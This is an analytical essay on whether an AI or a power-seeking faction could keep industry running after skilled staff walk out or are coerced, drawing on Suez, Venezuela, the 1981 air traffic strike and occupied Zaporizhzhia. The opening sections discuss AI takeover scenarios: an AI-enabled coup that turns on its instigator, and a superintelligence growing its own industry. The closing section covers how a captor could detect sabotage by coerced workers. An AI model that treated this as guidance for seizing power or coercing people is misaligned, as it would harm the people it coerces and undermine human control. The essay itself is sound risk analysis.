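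In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president installs AI systems throughout the government and demands that they put presidential directives first. Officials resign in protest, and the president fills their posts with AI. Mass resignations would once have seriously threatened such a plan. The danger exists even if the AI has no bad aims of its own. The report warns that it might have them, in which case the coup could succeed and the AI could then turn on the person who launched it.

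Forethought states that this requires AI far beyond the systems of 2025. It considers AI that outperforms top human experts and can control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. It therefore assumes from the start that such AI could run power stations and factories without human workers.

A coup leader could get by with much less than Cotra's self-sufficient AI, which has to replace all human workers permanently. A ruler facing a strike only has to replace enough workers at the most important plants to hold out until the strikers give in, and can keep buying spare parts from abroad in the meantime. To take invented figures, if AI and a few loyal engineers could keep the power on for three months and the strikers' savings would last for two, the strike would probably fail even though nobody had learned how to overhaul a turbine. Automation can therefore weaken the staff's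 bargaining position long before it makes them unnecessary.

Binder extends the point from employees to citizens. Governments have had a reason to listen to their people because they needed them to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. Rulers who live off oil wells can already ignore most of their people, and he fears that full automation could put every state in that position. But even these rulers have to keep on good terms with the citizens who run the wells.

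### Bypassing existing industry

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would need today's industry for long. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another supplement to their book, they point out that self-replicating factories already exist. Algae are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. Like all living cells, they contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins according to genetic instructions. They argue that an AI that understood biology well enough could write its own instructions, use the resulting proteins to make better tools, and eventually grow a new industrial base, including power plants.

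If this worked, most of what staff know today, such as how to recoat an electrode or tune a lithography machine, would become irrelevant. The AI would still need its current data centres to last until the replacement was ready, and somebody would have to do the early laboratory work. Cotra, who takes this route seriously as an alternative to robots, imagines AI systems directing both people and robots in the lab. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, so the AI would need a different set of unwritten skills, though perhaps a much smaller one.

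The two writers' best guess is that a superintelligence could develop such technology, but they say their wider argument does not depend on it. The takeover story in their book does not use this technology, so someone who rejects the idea has still not answered the rest of their argument.

Lee objected in his Understanding AI review that even a superintelligence would have to run slow, error-prone experiments on living things. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* and grant part of it. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip is only two and a half times as fast. Likewise, an AI that thought thousands of times faster than people would spend most of its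 time waiting for results.

They think AI could reduce the waiting, however. It might find the answer in existing data, run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel instead of one slow, reliable test, or build a device that would work whichever of its ten best guesses was true. Astronomers first tested general relativity on new data in 1919, when they photographed stars during an eclipse, but careful thinkers already had good reason to believe it because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The Human Genome Project finished two years early because its scientists kept improving their methods.

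These examples show that intelligence can make some experiments unnecessary, which Lee can accept, but not that it can do so for nearly all of them. General relativity describes planets and starlight, which are far simpler than a living cell. The genome project was scheduled to take fifteen years, so finishing two years early still meant thirteen years of work. An AI with vastly more ability might do much better, but neither case shows how much better.

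Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but very little about how difficult particular technologies would be for it to build. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, would like people to pick one technology, specify how many AIs there are and what equipment they have, and estimate how long they would take to build it. It knows of only one public attempt, Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build and that might double in size within weeks. It considers the growth rates of living things weak evidence on their own. It mentions fruit flies, but the same applies to algae. Until somebody makes such an estimate for self-replicating factories, there is little evidence for any confident figure for how soon AI could bypass existing industry, whether a year or a century.

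### Where the two sides part

Leaving aside entirely new technology, the disagreement comes down to five questions about existing plants.

- Can a seizer replace the staff who leave? Lee thinks much of their knowledge belongs to a few thousand specialists. If retired workers, sister plants and suppliers know enough of the same things, a walkout is a nuisance and not a disaster.
- Can a seizer compel the staff to stay and do the job properly? AI Impacts thinks the people an AI would need are too many and too scattered. Cotra expects the number to shrink until coercing a few of them, or winning them over, is enough.
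- Can capable newcomers work out what is missing from the machines and documents? Lee thinks this could take decades in chipmaking, whereas Cotra expects a good enough learner to manage by reading and trial and error.
- How long do plants keep running in the meantime? Five years of running time would make a two-year delay harmless, but a grid that failed in a week would end the attempt before any learning could begin.
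- How much of the work can AI learn, and who or what will carry it out? Cotra thinks poor control is what mainly holds robots back, and that better AI will fix it. Lee thinks their hands, cost and reliability will take much longer to improve.

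## Canals, oil fields and control towers whose skilled staff walked out

Governments have had to run complicated systems after most of the experts left, much as in Lee's hypothetical about vanished chip workers. Egypt lost most of its canal pilots in 1956, Iran its foreign oil technicians in 1951, Venezuela almost half the staff of its oil company in 2003, and the United States most of its air traffic controllers in 1981. Output hardly changed in one case and collapsed in others, though the worst collapses had causes besides missing knowledge.

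### The Suez Canal, 1956

A ship going through the Suez Canal takes on a pilot, who knows the channel and tells the helmsman how to steer. The pilots worked for the Suez Canal Company, which was French but largely British-owned. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company on 26 July 1956, and the pilots kept working for another seven weeks. The company then enticed them to quit to wreck the canal's operations, according to Dickson (2021), in *Egypt Attempts to Nationalize the Suez Canal*.

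At midnight on a Friday in September, 93 Suez Canal pilots walked out. Time magazine reported that Egypt had 65 pilots left, only 33 of whom had experience of the canal. If all 93 who left were experienced, Egypt had lost almost three-quarters of its experienced pilots. The first convoy, of 13 ships, left Port Said at 2:30 the next morning. Another convoy, of 29 ships, the largest in months, came up from the Red Sea and arrived on schedule twelve hours later.

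A week after the walkout, Time reported that 301 ships had passed through the canal since the pilots left and 2,432 since nationalisation. Traffic was therefore about 43 ships a day both before and after the walkout. The Egyptians ran two convoys a day for a few days and then went back to the usual three. Some French and British ships had gone round the Cape of Good Hope instead, which helped to prevent queues.

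Time's correspondent John Mecklin travelled on the Italian supertanker Coraggio, one of the most difficult ships to take through the canal. Its propellers turned within inches of the bottom and churned up mud, which tended to make the ship swing from side to side, and its tanks were full of explosive gas. The pilot, Ibrahim el Shiaty, had ten years' experience there. He was one of only seven remaining pilots, three Egyptians and four Greeks, qualified to handle big ships under the old company's rules. The Greeks had stayed because their government persuaded them to, and Dickson considers them an important reason the canal kept operating until Egypt could recruit more pilots.

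Helmut Wilters, a former pilot on Germany's Kiel Canal, stood beside Shiaty and took notes while Shiaty taught him. Wilters was one of 50 to 60 volunteers from several countries training to replace the men who had left. Egypt planned to put 60 more Egyptian pilots to work after only a month's training.

Piloting suited this kind of training. Wilters already knew how to take a ship through a canal and only had to learn what was particular to Suez. Every full trip covers the same 103 miles, so a trainee could watch the whole job in a day and ask an expert about anything he didn't understand. Someone learning to overhaul a turbine might wait years to see it done a second time. The ships also brought their own captains and crews, and at least some of the canal's shore technicians had stayed. But Wilters learned by taking notes from the few experts who remained, and he couldn't have trained this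 way if they had left too.

Those experts worked very hard. Shiaty's trip on the Coraggio was his third full-length one in five days, and his next ship was due out at dawn. The weather had been perfect for the first convoys. Insurers were less confident than Nasser and had raised their rates for the canal by 150%. The trial lasted only about six weeks, because Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt at the end of October. Egypt sank ships in the canal, which stayed closed until late March 1957. The new pilots evidently managed well enough after it reopened. In May 1958 the MP Emrys Hughes told the House of Commons that more ships were going through than when the British pilots left (Hansard, 1958).

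### The Abadan refinery, 1951

Iran had faced a harder task five years earlier, when it nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, whose refinery at Abadan was the largest in the world. Papers Past's *Withdrawal of Britons*, a newspaper report from August 1951, describes the last British, Indian and Pakistani technicians leaving the southern oilfields, while 360 British employees stayed at the refinery as a skeleton staff. The skeleton staff left in early October. Time's *Iran: Darkness in Abadan* reported that by then all but a handful of the company's 3,500 British oilmen had gone home, and the gas flares that used to light the night sky had gone out.

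Abadan's dark sky and low output are poor evidence of how much the remaining workers knew, because even a full staff would have had little reason to refine much oil. Iran faced a British-led boycott of its oil, and the CIA estimated that small increases in crude production elsewhere, along with fuller use of existing refineries, could replace everything Iran exported. The company raised output at its refineries in Europe, Australia and the Middle East, according to Norouzi (2025), in *First Full Statement On Situation In Iran*.

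A better guide is the State Department's *NIE-46* (1951), an intelligence report dated 25 September 1951. The Iranian government admitted that it could not run the industry without foreign help, but it expected to hire technicians of other nationalities if the British refused. The report predicted that any attempt to operate without British aid would end in disillusionment, though Iran would probably manage to restore limited production eventually, at a much greater cost per unit. This was only a forecast, and it described a loss of expertise that would reduce production and make it more expensive, but not end it permanently.

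The boycott and the loss of staff would also have made each other worse. The State Department expected that Iran, without oil income, would give up importing many capital goods, including machinery and spare parts for the oil industry. A plant that can't sell its output may therefore stop running sooner, because its owner can't pay for parts.

Iran never got the chance to show how well it could run its oil industry. British and American intelligence organised a coup in 1953, and the following year a consortium of eight large oil companies, most of them British or American, took over the industry. *Resource Imperialism and Resistance* (Biglari and Abdul Razak, 2023) describes this takeover and also mentions Shell's Deer Park refinery, which kept running without its usual workforce during a major strike in 1962 and 1963 because Shell had automated so much of the work. But Shell had advantages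 that Iran lacked, including customers and a normal supply of parts.

### Venezuela's oil company, 2002 to 2003

Venezuela still had buyers for its oil, so its case shows the effect of losing staff more clearly. On 2 December 2002 a strike intended to force President Hugo Chávez from office spread through the state oil company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA). Chávez broke the strike early the next year and dismissed more than 18,000 of PDVSA's roughly 40,000 employees. Losses were heaviest among the most highly trained staff. The company lost 75% of its engineers, 70% of its research scientists and 50% of its refinery employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Venezuela's Oil Workers Moving On*.

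Both sides had political reasons to exaggerate, and their production figures differ widely. Inter Press Service, a news agency, reported that output fell from its usual 2.5 to 3.0 million barrels a day before the strike to a low of 25,000. Former PDVSA officials quoted in the Oil & Gas Journal's *PDVSA workers oppose takeover of PDVSA by Chávez* put output at 3.2 million before the strike and 340,000 during it, and said that outside licensees were producing half of the 340,000.

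The low point in production is weak evidence of the effect of missing knowledge, because Chávez's opponents controlled the company during the strike and had deliberately slowed production to a trickle. The effect of losing the experts is easier to see afterwards, when the government was trying to produce as much as it could without them. It called in retired employees, students, soldiers and people from nearby communities, and hired 5,000 new staff, according to the trade publisher Hart Energy.

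Production recovered quickly at first. By February 2003 the government claimed 1.9 million barrels a day, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Venezuela's oil strike may be over, but industry faces high hurdles* reported that output had risen faster than many analysts expected. According to the Los Angeles Times (2003), even the strikers accepted in March that output was about 2 million and still rising. By November the government claimed 3.3 million, while outside agencies estimated 2.6 million, according to the Houston Chronicle (2003). If the agencies were right, nine months after losing almost half its staff PDVSA was producing about 80% of the 3.2 million barrels a day that its former officials gave as the earlier level. Compared with the lower estimates of earlier output, it had recovered almost completely.

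The recovery then seems to have stalled. The Los Angeles Times reported that by 2005 PDVSA still had not regained its late-2002 level of production, and that the dismissals were an important reason. Neglect can take time to show in an oil field, because wells may go on producing while sand builds up and pressure falls. In 2003, the Houston Chronicle had reported that PDVSA's contractors had much less work than before, and took this as a possible sign of further decline. It is hard to say how much of the later shortfall came from lost skill, because Chávez was also bringing a previously independent company under political control.

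Chávez had made the lost skills harder to recover. *Venezuela's loss of thousands of oil workers has been other countries' gain* (2014) explains that he barred the strikers from working for PDVSA or any company that did business with it. PDVSA therefore could not get their knowledge back through its contractors. Many strikers took that knowledge abroad, including a former planning specialist who told the Los Angeles Times about his new job with an oil company in Saudi Arabia.

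### American air traffic controllers, 1981

In 1981 the US government lost many of its air traffic controllers within days. It already owned the control towers, so this was not a seizure. About 11,400 of 17,272 controllers went on strike on 3 August, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board. Two days later President Ronald Reagan dismissed those who had not returned.

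The number of fully qualified controllers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), who can work every position in their area, fell 74%, from 13,200 to about 3,400. These figures come from McLure (1986), *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities*, testimony to Congress by an official of its audit office, the General Accounting Office. The FAA had usually needed four to five years to train each fully qualified controller.

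Yet the NTSB found that the weakened system could handle 75% to 83% of the airline flights scheduled before the strike without controllers abandoning any basic safety procedure. Roughly a quarter of the qualified controllers, helped by less qualified colleagues, were therefore handling about four-fifths of the traffic.

Part of the explanation is that the FAA had more controllers before the strike than it thought it needed. It also cut flights selectively. Dollars & Sense's *The Economics of the Air Controllers' Strike* reports a cut of 25% overall but 50% at major airports during rush hours. A control tower needs the most controllers at its busiest time, so spreading flights across the day lets fewer people handle nearly as many flights. A seizer could save labour in the same way at any plant that can turn customers away at peak times, though not at one that has to run at a steady rate.

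The FAA lifted the last of its special restrictions in December 1983, 28 months after the strike, but its workforce took much longer to recover. In September 1985 the FAA still had only 8,300 fully qualified controllers, even though the government had changed its promotion rules so that trainees could qualify in about half the usual time. Only 58% of recruits passed the FAA's academy, and many of the graduates later failed or left. The New York regional centre had lost 243 fully qualified controllers and replaced only 57.

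The shortage was hard on the remaining staff. At six sites serving northern New Jersey, traffic had grown by more than 18% since 1981, while the number of fully qualified controllers had fallen by 44%. Staff at the New York centre worked 54,000 hours of overtime in a year. Of the supervisors surveyed, 65% said the lack of qualified controllers was harming safety, although most respondents still rated the system's overall safety as adequate or better. At five of the sites, 77% of the radar controllers said they had to handle too much traffic at peak times, but their managers thought this was true of only 1%.

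Rehiring some of the controllers the government had dismissed would have been the quickest way to get experienced staff, but GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1986) found that 60% of working controllers and 85% of facility managers opposed taking any of them back, partly because of the effect on morale. So the FAA trained new people instead. It tested more than 400,000 applicants and finished rebuilding the workforce only in mid-1992, almost eleven years after the strike, according to *Recovery of the FAA Air Traffic Control Specialist Workforce, 1981-1992* (Broach, 1998).

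The difference between 28 months and eleven years matters for both running time and relearning time. The FAA restored traffic long before it replaced the lost skill, by asking more of the people who remained. If many of them had retired early or fallen ill, the FAA would have had few others to rely on.

### Hidden defects

A badly made product can look fine when it leaves the factory, so it is harder to notice than a ship running aground. The best evidence comes from Bridgestone/Firestone's tyre plant in Decatur, Illinois. Its workers struck in July 1994, and the company hired replacements almost immediately. By May 1995 the plant employed 1,048 replacement workers and 371 permanent ones. The union offered to end the strike that month, but the dispute lasted until December 1996, while strikers gradually returned to work beside their replacements. In August 2000 Firestone and Ford recalled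 14.4 million tyres, many from Decatur, because the tread could suddenly come off.

Krueger and Mas (2002), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, tested whether the dispute had made the tyres worse. They compared Decatur with Firestone plants in Joliette, Quebec, and Wilson, North Carolina, which made the same size of tyre. Joliette had a shorter strike but hired no replacements, and Wilson had no strike. Krueger and Mas measured how much injury and property damage claims rose for tyres made at Decatur from 1994 to 1996, then subtracted any change at the other two plants over the same years. They adjusted for the number of tyres made and for the tyres' age and model. Claims for the Decatur tyres were 339% higher than they would otherwise have been. They estimated that the extra defects had killed about 46 people before the recall.

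Firestone's own tests support this. Its engineers ran tyres at increasing speeds until they burst, and those made in Decatur during the dispute failed about 17 miles sooner than expected from other years and plants. But every one of them had already passed the standard for its speed rating. A manager who relied on that standard would have thought the tyres were good, and drivers discovered the problem years later.

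The timing of complaints about the tyres doesn't fit what seems the obvious explanation, that the replacements were inexperienced. Complaints rose for tyres made in early 1994, when the company was demanding concessions and the old workforce was still there. They were relatively low for tyres made in early 1995, when many replacements were at work, and highest for those made in late 1995 and early 1996, when replacements and returning strikers worked side by side. One retired worker did say that it took two years to become a good tyre builder, and that many of the people he found in the plant after the strike didn't know how to do the job.

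Krueger and Mas therefore blame the bad feeling between the workers, or the dispute as a whole, more than the newcomers' lack of skill. They also suggest that the plant may have become less careful about scrapping faulty tyres in late 1995. During the dispute it had scrapped more tyres than expected, so it may have caught many of the novices' early mistakes. They call their evidence circumstantial and warn against generalising from one company, but their findings suggest that getting the old staff back may not restore the old quality. That would worry anyone who relied on unwilling staff, as Russia has at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine.

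Other disputes had similar effects. *Labor Unrest and the Quality of Production* (Mas, 2008) found that buyers at auctions paid noticeably less for construction machines made at the affected Caterpillar plants during the company's labour disputes of the 1990s. Mas put the loss from the machines' poorer quality at $400 million or more. *Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) found that nurses' strikes in New York State raised deaths among hospital patients by 18.3%. Deaths rose whether or not the hospital hired replacement nurses, according to ASRN's *Study: Nursing Strikes Erode Patient Care*. This might be because qualified nurses from elsewhere don't know how that particular ward works, though Gruber said he did not know the reason.

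Hidden defects make it hard for a seizer to tell when relearning is complete. A factory may produce as many spare parts as before, but its new owner may discover that the parts are faulty only after fitting them throughout the power grid.

### Where the replacements came from

Egypt, Venezuela and the United States could all recruit openly. Egypt had the widest choice, drawing pilots from countries including the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. The FAA could hire only US citizens as controllers but still had hundreds of thousands of applicants. A faction that most countries refused to deal with would have far fewer people to choose from, and an AI that had killed everyone would have none. Suez doesn't refute Lee, because the chip workers who could have trained the newcomers in his scenario have vanished too.

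| Case | Specialists lost | Training time | Outside replacements | Time to recovery | Lasting damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal pilots, 1956 | 93 of 158, and perhaps three-quarters of those who knew the canal | About a month for some recruits | Pilots from several countries | A few days | None apparent by 1958 |
| Abadan refinery, 1951 | All but a handful of 3,500 British staff | Unknown | Foreign technicians Iran hoped to hire | Unknown, as foreign companies took over in 1954 | Impossible to separate from the boycott |
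| Venezuela's oil company, 2003 | 75% of engineers and 50% of refinery staff | Unknown | Retired staff, soldiers, students and new recruits | About 80% of earlier output or more in nine months, but still incomplete in 2005 | Experts working abroad and a stalled recovery |
| US air traffic controllers, 1981 | 74% of the fully qualified | 4 to 5 years, later about half that | More than 400,000 applicants | 28 months for traffic, almost 11 years for the workforce | Years of overtime and strain on safety |

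## Staff made to work under occupation

The Suez pilots could walk out because nobody stopped them. An occupying army can close the roads, threaten people who refuse to work and reward those who agree. If unwilling experts work well under these conditions, the army doesn't have to learn what they know. Russia has been trying these methods since 2022 at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in southern Ukraine, and other governments tried them several times in the twentieth century.

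### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station

Zaporizhzhia is the largest nuclear power station in Europe. Before the war, the plant employed about 11,500 people, and its six reactors supplied more than a fifth of Ukraine's electricity. Russian troops captured it in early March 2022, the first time a foreign army had taken over a working nuclear plant. Many employees fled, but others stayed because the plant's Ukrainian managers asked them to keep the reactors safe, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The nuclear option* (2026).

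About two weeks later, around ten men arrived from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. Most came from the Balakovo nuclear plant on the Volga. Witnesses said that these men watched the Ukrainians work and held meetings with the director and chief engineer, but did no maintenance themselves. The plant generated power for six months under occupation, with Ukrainians doing most of the skilled work, until the last reactor stopped supplying the grid on 11 September 2022.

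This is good evidence that captive staff will do skilled work, but these staff had other reasons to do it carefully. Most of them lived in Enerhodar, the town beside the plant, where an accident would have endangered their families. Their own managers had also asked them to stay, and Russia had not yet made them change employers.

That changed in October 2022, when President Vladimir Putin signed a decree transferring the plant to Russia. The new management began forcing employees to sign contracts with Rosatom. About 2,500 refused, according to Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that legally owns the plant. The Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds found in *Seizing Power* (2025) that Russian forces had detained and tortured at least 78 employees. One of them, a diver named Andriy Honcharuk, died after officers beat him at a police station.

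The Kyiv Independent's *Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant left with just 22 reactor operators* reports figures that Energoatom gave in February 2026 for the plant's most highly trained staff. Before the war, the plant had 159 licensed specialists, the only people allowed to operate the reactors directly. Their training takes about ten years. Of these specialists, 122 left and 15 refused contracts, so only 22 remained, or about one in seven. The figures don't distinguish those who fled the fighting in the first weeks from those who left later to avoid working for Rosatom. They also depend on how easy it was to leave, so a seizer who controlled every border might keep more staff.

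The violence probably drove away some of the people Russia most needed. According to the Ukrainian news site Babel, Truth Hounds concluded that the abusers deliberately targeted certified staff and specialists with unique technical skills. Viacheslav Huba, an Energoatom adviser, said employees who had escaped would never return to work beside Rosatom's people because they feared the Russian security service.

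### How Russia filled the posts

Russia operates reactors of the same type at home, so it already employed people who understood the basic design, an advantage few seizers would have. Yuriy Chernichuk, the director Russia installed, told an interviewer that specialists from Russian nuclear plants come to Zaporizhzhia on rotation. In his account, reported by Nuclear Engineering International, the plant trains and tests them, and they start work only once the Russian regulator has approved them. The plant also trains young recruits through a university in Sevastopol.

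It also made its existing operators train to run more units. Control room operators used to hold a licence for either units 1 to 4 or units 5 and 6. In early 2024 IAEA inspectors, who have been stationed at the plant since September 2022, watched them practise on simulators for the other units so that they could work on all six.

By then the plant had 4,500 staff, according to the IAEA (2024), and only 119 of about 260 posts at its training centre were filled. Half of those 119 were new. From 1 February 2024 the plant no longer admitted anyone who still worked for Energoatom. Yet later that month, two years into the occupation, the inspectors noted that many of the control room operators still held Ukrainian authorisations, so Russia was still relying on people Ukraine had trained.

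A Russian engineer who knows the reactor type still has to learn this particular plant. According to a 2024 commentary from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, newcomers usually spend months shadowing experienced operators. Ukraine had also been upgrading the plant for thirty years without telling Russia what it changed. Chernichuk acknowledges that much of the electrical equipment the plant bought abroad after 1991 differs significantly from Russian equipment, and he says Rosatom will have to replace it or confirm that it works. Replacing it would be expensive but would let Rosatom fit the plant to what its engineers already know.

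### Whether the plant has enough staff

Energoatom describes a severe shortage of qualified people. Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, told the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) in July that more than 1,000 operating staff were on duty, which he called more than enough for reactors in cold shutdown. He also said that 4,300 people had signed contracts and more than 460 had the necessary Russian permits and licences, but did not say for which posts.

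The two sides may be counting different people. Energoatom's 22 are the remaining holders of its licences, whereas Rosatom's 460 hold Russian papers. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) reports that inspectors found at least three authorised people in each of the six control rooms, or 18 at a time. Covering the whole week with five crews would take 90 people, far more than 22, which suggests that Russia has authorised many new operators.

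The competence of the new staff is harder to judge. Security personnel sometimes prevented inspectors from talking openly with staff, and the IAEA says it needs more information before it can fully assess the new staff's training and qualifications. When inspectors watched an emergency exercise in November 2023, the participants seemed to be following a script written for that scenario rather than the plant's general procedures and checklists. The exercise may have taught them how to respond to that accident, but it did not show whether they could handle a different one.

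The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in April 2026 that staffing was "not a major issue". The Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'* (2026) also quotes him as saying the plant is adequately staffed "considering it is in cold shutdown". In cold shutdown, the nuclear reaction has stopped and the reactor has cooled, so the crew's main job is to keep the fuel cool. Energoatom and Rosatom each have an interest in who gets the plant, and the IAEA needs Russian permission to be there. Still, Grossi's judgement that there are enough staff for cold shutdown agrees with what the inspectors saw, and it is consistent with Energoatom's figures if Russia has licensed enough other people.

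Running six reactors at full power would take many more workers. Chernichuk says even the full 2021 workforce could not do everything a restart requires, and that he would bring in two Russian repair contractors. He doesn't expect a shortage of staff to prevent the restart.

Maintenance has suffered. In 2023 the plant mostly limited itself to visual checks, cleaning, tests and repairs of faults it had noticed, which it blamed on a shortage of spare parts. When boric acid leaked at unit 6, staff told the inspectors that a whole department used to clean up such spills, but there were no longer enough people. In the summer of 2025 the inspectors still found maintenance less thorough than normal, although no major new problem had appeared. The IAEA had warned that safety equipment would deteriorate if this continued. Some of the damage might become apparent only when Russia tried to restart a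 reactor.

### Why the reactors are still off

By November 2026 the Russian regulator had licensed units 1, 2 and 6 of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, but none of the plant's reactors was generating electricity. World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator considers licence for Zaporizhzhia unit 3* (2026) quotes the plant's operators as saying that a licence does not guarantee a restart. The IAEA had expected the licences to require the plant to solve its problems with cooling water and outside power before any reactor left cold shutdown.

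The front line runs close to the plant. Grossi and Likhachev agreed in June 2025 that restarting it during the fighting would be unwise, and in September 2026 Likhachev told RIA Novosti that Rosatom had an approved restart plan but would wait until the military risks were gone. The war also makes the staffing problem worse. The plant has told inspectors that it struggles to recruit people to work so near the front, and Chernichuk said in October 2026 that a Ukrainian strike had killed an eleventh employee, a bus driver who took staff to work.

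The plant is short of water because an explosion destroyed the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 and emptied the reservoir that used to refill its cooling pond. Eleven new wells supply about 250 cubic metres an hour, which is enough for six shut-down reactors but not for running ones. The pond fell from 16.67 metres when the dam was destroyed to 13.43 metres in August 2025. The plant has designed a pumping station that could supply one or possibly two reactors, but expects to build it only after the war.

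The electricity supply is unreliable too. A shut-down reactor still needs outside power to cool its fuel, and in the summer of 2025 only one of the plant's ten outside lines was working. On 25 November 2026 the plant lost all outside power for the 28th time since the invasion. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026) reported that it ran on diesel generators until 5 December and turned off the heating on site to save fuel. Repairs to the line, on the northern side of the Dnipro river, had to wait for a local ceasefire, the ninth of the war. Even with every expert at the plant working for it, Russia could not have made that repair, because the line was across the front.

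Russia would also have nowhere to send much of the plant's power. Three of the four main lines that carried its output are out of action, and the fourth goes to Ukrainian territory. Enerhodar uses at most 15 megawatts, while one reactor produces 1,000.

The fighting, the water shortage and the power lines would each have kept the reactors off even if all 159 licensed operators had signed contracts. The four-year shutdown therefore doesn't show whether compulsion would work at full power. The best available estimate of how long a restart would take comes from Grossi, who said in 2025 that Russia could restart one reactor at a time over a period of months, and that all six might take more than a year. If he is right, relearning would take far less than the ten years needed to train a licensed operator, because Russia can borrow people from its other plants. An occupier with no similar plants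 might need the full ten years.

### Whether conquest pays

Political scientists have debated the broader question of whether an army that conquers an industrial country can profit from its economy. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman argued that a ruthless occupier can extract a great deal. Many had thought otherwise, because nationalism would make people resist and a modern economy would be too complicated to run by force. Liberman's argument was that an industrial society produces a large surplus, and its people depend on wages and rations that the occupier can cut off. Its railways, telephones and police files also help the occupier control them. Most people would therefore go on working, and most employers would try to keep their firms in business.

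One of Liberman's harder cases is the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, which French and Belgian troops occupied in January 1923 after Germany fell behind on reparations. The German government told people there not to cooperate and paid the wages of those who stopped work. Railwaymen left their posts, so France and Belgium ran the trains with their own railwaymen. The occupiers expelled more than 100,000 people, but for months they got much less coal than Germany had been delivering before the occupation.

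Germany gave up the resistance in September, after printing money to support it had helped destroy the currency. The mine owners then agreed to resume deliveries, and the occupation became profitable. The miners still knew as much about mining as before, but nobody could pay them to refuse any longer. The outcome supports Liberman's view that resistance is hard to sustain, but organised refusal did work for as long as somebody outside the occupiers' control could fund it.

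Germany did much better in western Europe after 1940. French payments to Germany were among the largest transfers one country has ever made to another, and factories in France, Belgium and the Netherlands filled German orders. The Germans usually left local managers and workers in place, so they did not have to learn how each factory ran. In the spring of 1941 about 100,000 miners in northern France did go on strike, but the Germans broke the strike with arrests and deportations. Miners also produced less as the war went on, but they were short of food, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline was deliberate.

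Stephen Brooks replied to Liberman in *Producing Security* (2005). He argued that the most advanced economies had become less rewarding to conquer, though he did not deny that occupiers had once profited from industrial economies. International companies now spread the production of a single product over several countries, so a conqueror might capture only one stage of it. More of an advanced economy's wealth also depends on what skilled workers know and on their willingness to innovate. Under occupation, these workers may emigrate or do only what they are ordered to do, and foreign companies may stop investing and withhold their technology. Brooks's argument applies much less to oil fields and mines, where the wealth is in the ground.

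Zaporizhzhia's experience partly supports both Liberman and Brooks. The old staff kept the plant generating under guard for the first six months of occupation, which fits Liberman's account. But most of the licensed operators left, and the plant depends on foreign suppliers, as Brooks's account would suggest. Some of the reactors contain American fuel, and Energoatom's head, Pavlo Kovtoniuk, has said that Russia lacks parts for the plant's Ukrainian control systems. Rosatom denies this and says it can make all the equipment and fuel the plant needs.

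However, electricity is an old and standardised product, so the plant is not a full test of Brooks's theory. A better test would be the conquest of a country that makes advanced chips or software, which has not happened since he wrote. In his argument about chips, a conqueror faces both reluctant engineers and dependence on foreign machines. It could partly overcome the engineers' reluctance with money or threats, but neither would help it obtain a machine that only a foreign firm can make.

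### German specialists in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union tried moving the experts instead of occupying their workplaces. In one operation in October 1946, Soviet soldiers put more than 2,000 German engineers, scientists and technicians on trains to the Soviet Union, many with their families. Few had any choice. The Soviet authorities gave them housing and technical work, and paid many of them well by local standards.

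One group of Germans had worked on the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. Led by Helmut Gröttrup, a guidance expert, they helped Soviet engineers understand the missile and then designed improved versions on an island in Lake Seliger. The Soviet Union never built a complete missile from these designs. Its own engineers questioned the Germans and studied their work, but kept them away from the main missile programme, and most of the group had gone home by the mid-1950s.

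German aircraft engine specialists contributed more directly. At a plant near Kuibyshev, now Samara, a team that included Ferdinand Brandner worked on a very powerful turboprop engine. It led to the NK-12, which still powers Russia's Tu-95 bombers.

The two groups differed in many ways, including how much their hosts trusted them, so no single cause explains the contrast. One difference was that the engine specialists were easier to judge by their results. A team can run an engine on a test stand, measure its power and fuel use, and take it apart if it breaks. Nobody could check a missile design as thoroughly without building and launching it. The missile engineers' hosts therefore learned what they could from the engineers and relied on Soviet engineers for the rest. This made sense for a government that had plenty of its own engineers and years to train them.

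### Telling good work from bad

A captor can reward good work and punish bad work only if he can tell them apart. This is easiest with a product like coal, which he can weigh at the end of every shift. Repairs are much harder to judge because the result may not appear for months and even honest work sometimes fails.

Invented figures make the difference clearer. Suppose that one captive mechanic in five is a saboteur. Pumps that an honest mechanic repairs fail within a month 10% of the time. The saboteur is careful, so his fail 15% of the time. When a pump fails, the chance that a saboteur repaired it rises only from 20% to about 27%. A captor who punished the mechanic after every failure would punish an honest one almost three times out of four. Suppose instead that one miner in five is deliberately working slowly, and that these miners miss their quota 90% of the time, while honest miners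 miss it 5% of the time. When a miner misses the quota, the chance that he is holding back rises from 20% to about 82%.

Keeping records of pump repairs would help the captor identify a saboteur, but slowly. Over 100 repairs, an honest mechanic would average ten failures and the saboteur 15, but about one honest mechanic in 14 would have 15 or more through bad luck. A mechanic who overhauls a turbine every few years would never do enough overhauls for the captor to detect sabotage this way.

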